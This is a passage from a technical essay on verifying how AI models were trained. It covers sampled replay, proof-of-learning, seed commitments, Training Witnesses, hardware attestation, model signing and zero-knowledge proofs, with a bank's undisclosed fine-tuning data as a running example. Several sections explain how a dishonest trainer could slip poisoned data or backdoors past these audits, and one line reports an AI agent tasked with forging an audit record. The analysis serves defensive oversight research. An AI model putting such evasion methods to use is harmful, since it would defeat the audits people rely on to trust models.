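Hatta accepts that it would be unreasonable to demand exact reproduction of a trillion-parameter model from most developers at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small, specialised models. Where full determinism is infeasible, Hatta would let a developer declare a numerical tolerance and a statistical test in advance, and let third parties rebuild only parts of the run.

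## The case for logs with sampled replay

Advocates of sampled replay start from Hatta's fallback, in which third parties rebuild only parts of a run. They think repeating whole runs will never be a routine check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. They would rather have the trainer record enough during the run for a verifier to repeat any small part of it later. If the trainer can't predict which parts the verifier will repeat, falsifying many of them becomes risky.

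### What a random sample catches

Suppose a verifier replays each step with probability q, and a replay always exposes an altered step. The verifier misses one altered step with probability 1 − q and misses all k altered steps with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Share of steps replayed | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps | 300 altered steps |
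| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a given sampling rate, the chance of catching a given number of altered steps doesn't depend on the length of the run. The verifier is as likely to catch a hundred altered steps among a million as among a thousand, but has to replay far more steps in the longer run.

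Many schemes sample intervals between checkpoints instead of single steps, so k must be the number of altered intervals. If a trainer falsifies 100 consecutive steps within one interval and the verifier replays 1% of the intervals, the chance of catching it is 1%, compared with 63% if the verifier sampled 1% of single steps.

The formula also fails if the trainer knows the sample in advance. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee replays intervals and votes on them, therefore draws the sample only after the trainer has committed to the final model and the saved states. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does the same for companies that pay others to fine-tune their models. In its worked example, a fine-tuning run for a 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier had ten steps to check, ranging from step 1 to step 74. The first seven passed, and the verifier stopped at the eighth, step 35. By then it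 had replayed 34 steps, because checking a step can mean repeating earlier ones. Checking a 1% sample can therefore take much more than 1% of the original run's computation.

### Proof-of-learning

Most of these schemes descend from *Proof-of-Learning*. Jia and colleagues designed it for two situations: an owner wants to prove that it trained a model that somebody else has copied, or an organisation wants to check the work of computers that do part of its training. The trainer keeps four kinds of record:

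- the weights at regular intervals
- the index numbers of the training examples in every batch
- a hash of those examples, so that the trainer can't invent suitable data later
- the hyperparameters and other settings for each step

The trainer encrypts the records so that only the verifier can read them, signs them, and publishes them with a timestamp. If the data are private, the trainer can publish only their hashes and hand over examples when the verifier asks, but this can still reveal much of the dataset. In the main experiments, training made 200 passes through the data, each 390 steps long. By the paper's formula, a verifier who replays one step per pass will eventually see about 40% of the dataset. The share would be much smaller for a language model trained on its data only once.

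The verifier first examines the initial weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the declared distribution. If they come from an existing model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a customer-service model would need that proof from whoever trained the base model.

The verifier then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, replays the steps between them, and accepts each pair if the resulting weights are within distance δ of the recorded ones.

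The original scheme checks the largest update in each pass through the data instead of picking these pairs at random. Jia and colleagues were worried about an attacker who steals a finished model, trains another model briefly from random weights, and joins the two histories. The false record then has only one bad step, at the join, and 200 random checks among 78,000 steps would find it with a probability of 1 in 390. Checking the largest updates finds it with the same number of checks, because the join is a huge jump between unrelated weights.

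The rule of checking the largest updates works less well for a pipeline review. An insider who trains on a batch of complaint letters makes an update of ordinary size, which the verifier has no reason to pick. An attacker who knows the rule can also make one honest update with a very high learning rate in every pass, and the verifier will waste its checks on those. Jia and colleagues suggest adding random checks for this reason.

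The scheme also assumes that a cheat wants to save computing power, so it aims to make a false record take at least as much computing power as honest training. An insider hiding a backdoor may be willing to do a full run. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the scheme with less computing power than honest training takes, so it can fail even against the cheats it was designed to stop.

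### Why the threshold is above zero

*Proof-of-Learning* describes a training step on real hardware as

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · ∇L_t + z_t

W_t is the weights and settings at step t, η is the learning rate, and ∇L_t is the gradient of the loss. The last term, z_t, is noise from the hardware and its low-level libraries. An honest verifier who starts from the same weights gets different noise, so a threshold of zero would reject honest trainers.

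Jia and colleagues measured the noise by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and comparing replay errors with the distance between two independently trained models. After a single step, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. After a replay of the whole run from the same initial weights and batches, it was about 96%, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error to 57%, but they slowed training a lot and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. With the larger ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the error at all.

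The threshold has to exceed the largest error of an honest replay and stay well below the distance between unrelated models, so the intervals between checkpoints must be short. In these experiments, saving one checkpoint per pass over the data was enough, and many teams already do this.

Any tolerance lets some tampering go undetected, and here it may let through a lot. The paper suggests, as one option, setting δ to the average size of a few updates, but a trainer who secretly replaced a small part of one batch would probably move the weights by much less than that. The sampling formula assumes that replaying an altered step always exposes it, which is not true with such a δ. Spreading poison thinly over many steps then helps the attacker, because each change stays below the threshold, whereas with exact replay it makes detection more likely.

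### Committing to the random seed

Choi and colleagues propose a stricter scheme than *Proof-of-Learning*, called proof-of-training-data. The record should let a verifier confirm that a particular dataset produced the model, even if the trainer devotes as many resources to cheating as to training. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier keeps them confidential.

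Such a trainer has two easy ways to make a false history look real. It can choose "random" initial weights that happen to be close to the model it wants, or it can design or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues block both by taking away the trainer's choice of seed. With H as a hash function and d_1 to d_a as the documents in the dataset, the seed is

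s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

The symbol ∘ means joining strings end to end. The trainer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can still run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the documents and which documents to hold out for validation. A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

Suppose the bank trained on complaint letters and later deletes them from the dataset it shows to the verifier. Deleting even one letter changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of all the other conversations. The bank's real checkpoints no longer match the training run that the new seed would produce. To make them match, the bank would have to find another dataset whose seed gives nearly the same order, and nobody knows a better method than guessing.

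The argument about initial weights is less complete. Choi and colleagues argue informally that training a neural network can produce a vast number of different final weights, so a random start is very unlikely to lead to a chosen set. They note that this isn't true of some models, such as linear regression, where every start leads to nearly the same answer.

### Testing for temporary overfitting

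The verifier still has to find out whether the checkpoints fit the declared order, preferably without retraining. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model fits a document unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then slowly fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on document d

where both losses come from the model with weights W. Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at one checkpoint and 3.18 at the next, while the loss on a particular document falls from 3.20 to 3.10. M then rises from 0 to 0.08. If the document really belongs to the interval between those two checkpoints, M should usually rise more there than anywhere else.

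The main experiment trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint right after each stretch of data. The same pattern appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia language models and was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

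A single document is weak evidence, but a verifier can combine many. It computes the median rise in M over documents from the whole dataset, then counts how many documents from the declared interval have a larger rise. If the declared order were false, about half of them would, as in a series of coin tosses. The test can only place a document in an interval, not at an exact step.

A similar comparison limits how much declared data the trainer could have skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall in the bottom tenth of held-out rises. If only 2% of the documents from the declared interval fall in that range, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of those documents, since skipping 20% would by itself account for the whole 2%.

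These tests need little computation because they only calculate losses, which takes about a third as much work as a training step. For each interval, the verifier needs four sets of losses, each covering 1% as many documents as the interval contains. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the original computation, excluding any replay.

### False histories that the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of false training histories on GPT-2. When they joined two separate runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data used before the join. Filling the gap with averages of the two models hid the jump, but these artificial checkpoints did not show the expected overfitting. The test for skipped data could distinguish complete intervals from ones in which the trainer had left out as little as 5% of the data.

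Undeclared extra data was harder to find. The overfitting test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. In the experiments, the researchers added data to a single interval, either 50% more web text or 5% more material from GitHub. The weights moved further in that interval than in neighbouring ones, so the verifier knew which interval to replay, and the replay confirmed that the checkpoint was wrong.

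Even the smaller addition was about 25 million tokens, far more text than the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment. Choi and colleagues say that the method would miss small additions and can't yet find backdoors. A trainer might also hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate so that the weights move less.

The full protocol replays intervals that look suspicious in the tests that need little compute, plus some chosen at random. The random ones matter because a trainer who adds data to every interval shifts all the test results together, so no single interval stands out.

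The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat an interval, which may be a problem if the trainer uses its own chips. One suggestion is to make the trainer repeat the interval on its own cluster with more frequent checkpoints, apply the tests that need little compute to those checkpoints, and continue until the remaining interval is small enough for the verifier.

The seed commitment doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. The trainer can still log every response from an environment and hash the log. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) does this, then replays the environment from its recorded seeds to confirm that the log can be regenerated. According to the paper, a match doesn't show that the claimed training procedure produced the log.

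### Training Witnesses: replay during the run

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma move the random checks into the run itself. A recording program works alongside the training program and writes their signed chain of records. At every step it does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update.
2. It turns a hash of the previous record and these fingerprints into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it selects the step for replay.
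3. For a selected step, it runs the declared update function again on the same inputs. It compares the weights' fingerprint and the whole optimizer state, and records one randomly chosen weight from each version.
4. If the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, it also records a hash of the full checkpoint and a sample of its weights.

The choice of which steps to replay depends on fingerprints already in the record, so the trainer can't learn that a step will escape replay and then decide to cheat on it. Each signing key works for one record and then produces the next key. The first record contains hashes of the initial state and the declared update function.

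The replay runs on the same machines as the training, which removes the hardware differences that made a generous threshold necessary in *Proof-of-Learning*. The update must still be deterministic on those machines. A verifier with no GPU can then check the chain on one processor core without keeping the whole record in memory.

The update function could also add data that isn't in the batch. If its code contained the complaint letters, for example, it could train the model on them whatever the batch was. Liu and Sharma therefore export the compiled program for one step, which has no access to outside variables, and limit its size. Data could also be hidden in the initial weights, so they assume that the verifier can inspect those.

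### Searching the batches

The recording program hashes each batch in two ways. One hash covers the whole batch and ties it to the chain. The other is a rolling hash, which covers every run of L tokens in the text, so that a verifier can look for a particular passage. For L = 3, it has the form

h = (x_1 · a² + x_2 · a + x_3) mod p

where x_1 to x_3 are token numbers, a is a fixed base and p a large prime. With a = 10, the tokens 4, 7 and 2 give 472. To move on to 7, 2 and 5, the program subtracts the 400, multiplies by 10 and adds 5, which gives 725. Because each hash follows from the last one so easily, hashing every window is fast.

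The bank's reviewers could hash windows from the complaint letters and search the record for them without reading any customer's conversation. If a window is missing, that passage wasn't in the declared batches. A copy of the letter with a few words changed could still be in them, because the hashes match only identical tokens. The search also relies on the replays to show that the model trained on the declared batches.

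### Compressing the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step would slow training too much, so the recording program first multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower one:

R = θQ

Each row of the weight matrix θ has n entries, and Q has n rows and l columns, with l much smaller than n. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The program then hashes the result R, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch.

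Different weights can have the same sketch, but only if they differ in many places. Take a row of three weights and a single column (1, 2, 3), leaving out the scaling to length 1. Changing any one weight changes the product. To hide a change, an attacker has to alter at least two weights, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second:

2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0

If Q is generated at random, then with probability 1, a change to a row can go undetected only if it alters at least l + 1 of the row's weights. With l = 20, an attacker would have to change at least 21 of the 2,000 weights in a row to hide the change.

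### The soundness theorem

Liu and Sharma prove that a verifier accepts a record with at least k invalid steps with probability at most

ε^k

where ε limits the chance that a single invalid step escapes. If ε were 0.99 for a 1% replay rate, this would be the basic sampling formula. For changes that affect the optimizer state, it is. Suppose an insider trains on the wrong batch with Adam, a standard optimizer that stores running averages of the gradients. The averages will be wrong, and a replay compares all of them.

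The worst case is much weaker. An attacker could leave the optimizer state correct and change only weights that the sketch doesn't reveal. The proof then relies on the one randomly chosen weight that goes into the record for each replay. With |θ| as the number of weights in the whole model, the limit becomes, apart from a negligible term for broken cryptography,

ε = 1 − 0.01 × (l + 1)/|θ|

For 2 billion weights and l = 20, the guaranteed chance of catching such a step is about 1 in 10 billion. The theorem is correct but guarantees almost no protection against this attack, so the evidence for the sketch has to come from experiments. The final checkpoint has a stronger guarantee because its hash covers all the weights.

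The proof makes four assumptions:

- The hashes, signatures and commitments are secure.
- The selection of steps is random and independent, and the verifier counts an abandoned run as a failure.
- A trusted part of the recording program makes sure that each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.
- The trainer has limited computing power.

The rule about abandoned runs matters more than Liu and Sharma suggest. With a 1% replay rate, a cheat who alters one step goes undetected 99% of the time on the first attempt, and one who alters 100 steps needs fewer than three attempts on average to get an acceptable record. Liu and Sharma write that it would take an average of 100 full training runs, but 100 is the average number of steps until the first replay.

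### Tests from 100 million to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested detection on a model with 100 million parameters. They swapped, added and removed training sequences, and replayed 1% of the steps. The detection rates closely matched their theory and were close to 100% for amounts of data that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. A method based only on overfitting missed most of the added data.

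In these tests, the altered sequences were spread evenly over the run. The basic formula gives a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents if each falls in a different step, but a 1% chance if an attacker puts them all in the same batch. The test results are therefore weak evidence of how well sampled replay would catch an attacker who knows how the sampling works.

In another experiment, Liu and Sharma attacked the sketch directly. They used an optimizer to try to change the small model's behaviour on chosen texts without changing its other behaviour or its sketch, and restricted it to directions that the sketch should not reveal. The sketch still detected every attempt they report. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one small model.

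The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the tests treat two sketches as different only if their relative difference exceeds about 1 in 100,000. Rounding can also matter within a replay. To save memory, the program recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, which may not restore exactly the same bits.

The largest test used a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, split across two GPUs. With 1% of the steps replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the extra work is copying data, which the system can do while the GPUs are waiting for each other. The overhead rose fairly smoothly from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, but a test on two GPUs is weak evidence about a cluster with thousands.

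### Software that the trainer cannot alter

The trainer owns the machines that run the recording program, so the scheme has to stop the trainer from writing a false record. In the theoretical version, the program's trusted part supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. This would be too slow in practice, so Liu and Sharma instead use an obfuscated virtual machine, a small program with scrambled code that holds the secret keys and checks the software around it. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code, or change it without making the record invalid.

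That is a strong assumption about someone with full control over the training script, memory and storage. A trainer who extracted the keys could predict which steps would be replayed, or sign an invented record. The recording program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against tampering within that interpreter as best-effort.

The software's developers have not had a professional security audit. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and told it to forge a valid record, which the agent failed to do in eight hours. This is weak evidence of security, since a determined insider would have months and could work with other people. For a company's internal review, the virtual machine may still be a useful obstacle. A regulator who distrusts the company would want something harder to break, such as keys inside a hardware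 chip, or would have to draw the sample and replay the steps itself.

### Doing better than the formula

A verifier who replays a uniformly sampled fraction q of the steps has at most a probability q of catching a single altered step, even if the logs are hashed and signed. Catching it 95% of the time therefore requires replaying 95% of the run. To do better, a scheme needs an extra assumption about the attack, the attacker or the people checking.

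A reviewer could choose which steps to replay by assuming that altered steps look unusual. *Proof-of-Learning* relies on large jumps in the weights, and Choi and colleagues also check whether expected signs of overfitting are missing. These checks work well for joined training histories and skipped data, but a few poisoned documents in an ordinary batch trigger neither check.

The case for sampled replay could rest on the assumption that an attack needs many altered steps. A model may well forget a backdoor that it learned in one step early in training. It has little time to forget one added in the last steps, so a verifier could replay all of those steps and sample the rest. The number of steps needed for a lasting backdoor has to be measured by experiment, and it probably varies with the model and the learning rate.

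A scheme can also rely on deterrence. Choi and colleagues assume a trainer who will lie only if it is likely to get away with it. Suppose a successful lie is worth G to the trainer and getting caught costs it C. With one altered step and a 1% sample, lying doesn't pay if

0.01 × C > 0.99 × G

so the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. A large fine could achieve that for a company that wants to save money on training. It would do much less against an employee who expects to have left by the time anybody checks.

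Finally, a scheme can rely on someone else repeating the whole training run, as the auditor does in the method of Srivastava and colleagues. Comparing hashes from the two runs then exposes even a single altered step, but sampling was supposed to avoid a second full run.

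## The case for attesting the execution

Supporters of attested execution want to verify a training run without repeating any of it. Aguirre and Millet argue that retraining can't confirm a model's documentation, because the new weights would differ from the old ones, and that repeating large runs would waste money and energy. They want a trusted system to certify training while it happens. If secure hardware signs a statement that a certain program read certain data and produced certain weights, a verifier only has to check the signature and compare hashes.

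Rounding differences can stop a replay from reproducing the recorded weights, but they don't affect an attestation, which contains the hash of whatever weights the original run produced. Nor does anyone have to regenerate the training data that a reinforcement learning run produces, because an attested program can hash every sampled answer and search result as it arrives.

Other researchers hope to replace the trusted hardware with a mathematical proof that the computation was correct. Verifiers would no longer have to trust a chip manufacturer, but such proofs are still far too slow to produce for a whole training run.

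### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a verifier find out what software is running on a machine that somebody else controls. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other software on the machine from reading or changing what runs inside. Intel's version for servers, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine from the host, meaning the software that starts and manages it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe how TDX produces its evidence. With the verifier's part added, the process looks like this:

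1. When the host creates the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module hashes the software in it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. If the virtual machine loads more software later, it adds the hashes to special registers. Nothing can overwrite these registers. The only permitted change is to replace the current value R with H(R ∘ h), the hash of R joined to the new hash h, so each register works like a hash chain.
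3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The virtual machine asks for a report. The processor puts together the measurement, the registers and 64 bytes of the virtual machine's choice, which include the nonce or a hash of it. It adds a code that only this processor can compute.
5. Another protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report.
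6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

Without the nonce, a trainer could run the approved software once, keep the report, and send it again after switching to other software.

The signature is useful only if the verifier knows that the key belongs to a genuine processor. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate for each processor's key and signs it, directly or through intermediate certificates, with a root key whose public half anyone can look up. The verifier follows these certificates back to the root. GPUs work similarly. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, and no software can read it.

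### From the program to the weights

The measurement covers the training program, but the data arrive later and the final weights don't exist until the run is over. The program inside the virtual machine therefore hashes them itself and puts the result into the 64 bytes that it controls. One way to do this is

D = H(n ∘ H(c) ∘ H(m) ∘ H(θ_0) ∘ H(θ_T))

- D is the value that goes into the report.
- n is the verifier's nonce.
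- c is the resolved configuration.
- m is the data manifest, which lists the hashes of the data files.
- θ_0 and θ_T are the initial and final weights.

A verifier can believe these hashes because the measurement identifies the program that computed them, and reviewers have read that program's code. Reviewers should check that the program hashes the same bytes it trains on. If it hashes a file on disk and then reopens it for training, the host could supply different contents the second time. Reviewers should also check that the program hashes everything it reads. If it downloads extra documents halfway through the run, the report will still be valid but won't include their hashes.

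Attestation can also control access to data. NVIDIA describes releasing decryption keys only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. A bank could encrypt its customer conversations and release the key only to the approved training program.

### AICert and Atlas

Aguirre and Millet's prototype, AICert, uses an older and simpler device, a security chip called the trusted platform module (TPM). As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and important system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the resulting weights. Unlike TDX, a TPM doesn't isolate the training program, but it allows training on ordinary GPUs.

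The prototype has many limits, most of which Aguirre and Millet list themselves. It covers only fine-tuning, works only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and accepts only data that are publicly available online. No third party has audited it. It also uses virtual TPMs, which Microsoft runs in software, so a verifier has to trust Microsoft as well.

AICert's certificate shows which data the fine-tuning program used, but somebody still has to examine that data. Aguirre and Millet therefore overstate what AICert can do when they write that a verifier could use it to attest that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge later that the project doesn't yet address poisoned datasets.

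*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends attestation from one training job to a model's whole history. The system, from Intel Labs, runs each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model, in a trusted execution environment. At the end of a stage, it collects the hashes of the stage's inputs and outputs and signs them with a key generated inside the environment. The signed record also contains the hashes of the records for those inputs, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back through fine-tuning to the base model and the datasets.

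Atlas publishes its records in a log that allows additions but no deletions. The log also holds reference hashes of approved datasets and software. Before a stage uses an input, the system checks who signed its record, whether its hash matches the reference, and whether the input went through the expected stages in the right order.

The prototype fine-tuned two models, BERT (a small language model from 2018) and one that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mainly because of generating records. Spoczynski and colleagues call the tests preliminary and don't break this figure down by model or hardware. They say that attesting GPUs is still an unsolved problem and leave distributed training to future work, so Atlas offers little evidence of how much overhead attestation would add to a large run.

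### What GPUs support

A large run needs protection for many GPUs at once and for the traffic between them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that if the verifier trusts only the processors, all traffic between them needs encryption. This is a problem in data-parallel training because the GPUs exchange gradients at every step, and these exchanges are larger and more frequent than the transfers of training data from the CPU.

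NVIDIA has added support for this in stages:

| Generation | Largest protected group | Encryption between GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200), single-GPU mode | One GPU per virtual machine | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs and four switches | No |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Eight GPUs | Yes |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Yes |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, attestation covers the GPUs and the switches that connect them, but NVIDIA removed the encryption between GPUs to improve performance. Someone with access to those connections might read or alter the gradients. Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits, but the software arrived later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user couldn't get the links between eight GPUs to work in a protected virtual machine,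 but later reported success with a newer driver.

The Rubin generation extends protection to a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that volume production of these systems was starting and that customers would receive them in the autumn. NVIDIA also offers a version without virtual machines, aimed at AI labs that want to run their models on dedicated servers without trusting the servers' owner.

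Even 72 GPUs are few for a large run. Meta's OPT-175B used 992, which would need 14 racks of that size. A verifier would need a report from each rack and evidence that the racks exchanged gradients only with one another. Those exchanges would have to use encrypted connections whose keys appear in the reports. Otherwise an unattested machine could join the run and contribute gradients computed from any data.

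NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with protection on, but its published benchmarks only cover running a finished model. On B300 GPUs, protection reduced the throughput of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.0% to 7.5%. Training depends much more on traffic between GPUs, so these figures may not apply to it.

### Which code wrote the output?

NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup. A training run may continue for weeks after that, during which the software in the protected environment can misbehave. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that popular machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, have had flaws that attackers could exploit while a program is running.

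Suppose the bank trains its customer-service model in a protected virtual machine. The approved program starts, and its measurement is correct. Later an attacker uses a flaw in a file-loading library to run other code in the same virtual machine. That code overwrites the final weights in memory just before the approved program hashes them. The report then contains the correct measurement, the correct data hash and an accurate hash of weights that the approved training code didn't write.

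A proof of execution is meant to close this gap by showing that the requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote to its output. Researchers had developed such proofs for small embedded processors, which can use special hardware to monitor memory. EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, uses software instead and runs on ordinary servers.

EVOLVE changes the program when it is compiled, so that nearly every write to memory first goes through a small monitor. (The exception is temporary local variables, which occupy a separate area.) The monitor also checks jumps to addresses that the program works out while running, because attackers often use these to reach code that shouldn't run. It keeps four flags:

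- The requested operation started.
- It finished.
- No forbidden write to memory took place.
- No forbidden jump took place.

If a different operation tries to write to the output, the monitor blocks the write and the third flag becomes 0. At the end, the input, the output and the flags go into the hardware report. A verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are 1.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on small classifiers of up to 29 megabytes, running on a CPU. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long.

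EVOLVE's tests didn't include training, and its monitor can't see writes on a GPU, where nearly all of a large model's weights change. A GPU version would also have to check large blocks of memory at once, because each check takes about half a microsecond. Checking each of OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion weights separately would add 13 minutes to a step that normally took 28 seconds. EVOLVE is therefore more convincing about what ordinary attestation lacks than about how to provide it for a large training run.

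### What a signature on a finished model proves

Signing a finished model is much easier than attesting its training. In April 2025, Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of a library for signing models. It supports Sigstore, a set of tools many software developers already use. Developers log in through an identity provider instead of guarding a signing key for years, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity. It also records every signature in a public log, so developers can notice if someone else signs a model in their name.

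The signature proves that the holder of a certain identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. Google recommends checking it when someone uploads the model to a public repository, builds it into an application or trains it further. The check protects well against tampering between the developer and the user, and helps show that the checkpoint in use is the one the developer released.

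However, the signature does not prove how the developer made the model. If an engineer at the bank trains on the complaint letters and the release manager signs the result, the signature is still valid. Google's guarantee begins "Assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An attestation of the run is meant to supply evidence for that assumption.

### Making someone check

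Attestations and signatures help only if somebody refuses to use a model without them. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a program that checks each model, dataset or software package before it enters a trusted environment. The gate admits the item, blocks it or quarantines it for human review, and records the reasons.

The gate reads two sets of signed claims. The training claims describe how the developer made the model. The release claims describe what users need to know to run the model safely, such as its file format, any code that comes with the weights, malware scan results, and the network and file access it needs. Each claim contains the hash of the model it describes, so nobody can attach it to another model.

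In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when opened. The gate scans the file and quarantines it, with a request for a signature or a safer format. If the organisation also opens the file in a sandbox and sees it connect to the internet unexpectedly, the gate can block the file.

Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. Their gate would still be a sensible place to enforce a pipeline review. The bank could have it block every checkpoint that lacks a hardware attestation leading back to an approved commit.

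### A worked attestation record

The bank's fine-tuning run had three branches. A GPU failure ended the first, and the discovery of complaint letters ended the second. Suppose the whole run took place on eight Blackwell GPUs in a protected virtual machine, and that the program issued a record with every checkpoint, covering the current branch up to that point. The record for the final checkpoint could look like this, with short codes standing for full hashes:

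| Field | Value | What the verifier compares it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Commit 7c1e | The commit that the reviewers approved |
| Software image | b40d | The image that two independent parties built from this commit |
| GPU reports | 0d5c, the hash of eight signed reports | NVIDIA's reference values for this GPU and firmware |
| Resolved configuration | e52c | The approved file, with a different log directory |
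| Data | 92ad, the hash of manifest 2 | The manifest that two reviewers approved after the letters came to light |
| Starting checkpoint | 88c4, including the optimizer state | The final checkpoint in the previous record |
| Steps | 2,001–5,995 | The approved length of the run |
| Final checkpoint | d15b | The hash of the checkpoint file |
| Previous record | c4e6 | The hash of the record for checkpoint 88c4 |
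| Nonce | 47f1 | The number that the verifier sent when the branch started |

With the record comes a report signed by the processor's key. It contains the measurement of the virtual machine, e8b3, and the hash of the whole record, 7b90. The verifier checks them in this order:

1. It follows the certificates from the processor's key to the manufacturer's root key, makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them, and checks the signature on the report.
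2. It hashes the record. If the result is 7b90 and the nonce is 47f1, this is the record that the virtual machine produced for this branch.
3. It calculates the measurement that image b40d should give on this type of machine and compares it with e8b3.
4. It checks the GPU reports, the configuration and the data manifest against the approved values.
5. It hashes the checkpoint file and compares the result with d15b.
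6. It repeats these steps for the previous record, which covers steps 1,001–2,000, and for the one before that, which starts from the base model.

The third step is essential because the processor has no information about commits. An insider could build an image from altered code and write "7c1e" in the record. The measurement would then differ from e8b3, but the verifier would notice only if it knew which image the approved commit produces, which requires a reproducible build.

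If an engineer had started the run from an old version of the code, the third step would have failed. The fourth would have failed if the run had used the old manifest, and the fifth if someone had registered last week's trial checkpoint. But none of these checks would have found the complaint letters in the original data, because the approved first manifest included them. The bank also converts the checkpoint to 8-bit precision before serving it, and needs another record of that conversion, with d15b as the input and the served file f802 as the output.

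### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For one training step, the statement could be:

"I know weights, an optimizer state and a batch with these hashes, and the approved update function turns them into a state with that hash."

The verifier learns that the step was valid but doesn't see the weights or the data. It needs no GPU, and it doesn't have to trust the maker of the trainer's processors. *Training Witnesses*, by contrast, depends on secrets hidden in scrambled software on the trainer's machines.

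To make such a proof, the trainer writes the computation as a very long list of equations, called constraints, between whole numbers, and then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Each multiplication and addition in the training step produces constraints, and each constraint takes work to prove. The work therefore grows with the amount of computation, even though the finished proof can be short.

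The numbers get large quickly. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimated the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. One matrix multiplication in its attention layers takes

2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 550 billion

multiplications, each followed by an addition. At about 90 constraints for each pair, that comes to 50 trillion constraints. At the speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would need almost 14 hours to prove this one matrix multiplication.

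A verifier can check a matrix product C = AB much faster than by recomputing it, by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. But the test works only in exact arithmetic, because floating-point numbers make the two calculations round differently, and the test would then reject honestly computed results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that integer training would avoid this problem. They say that no frontier model trains entirely in 8-bit integers, but OPEN-1B already uses them for most of its matrix multiplications.

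### Putting floating-point numbers into a proof

Earlier systems replaced floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which behave like integers. The proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. That may be acceptable for a single answer from a finished model, but over a training run the differences would build up and produce different weights.

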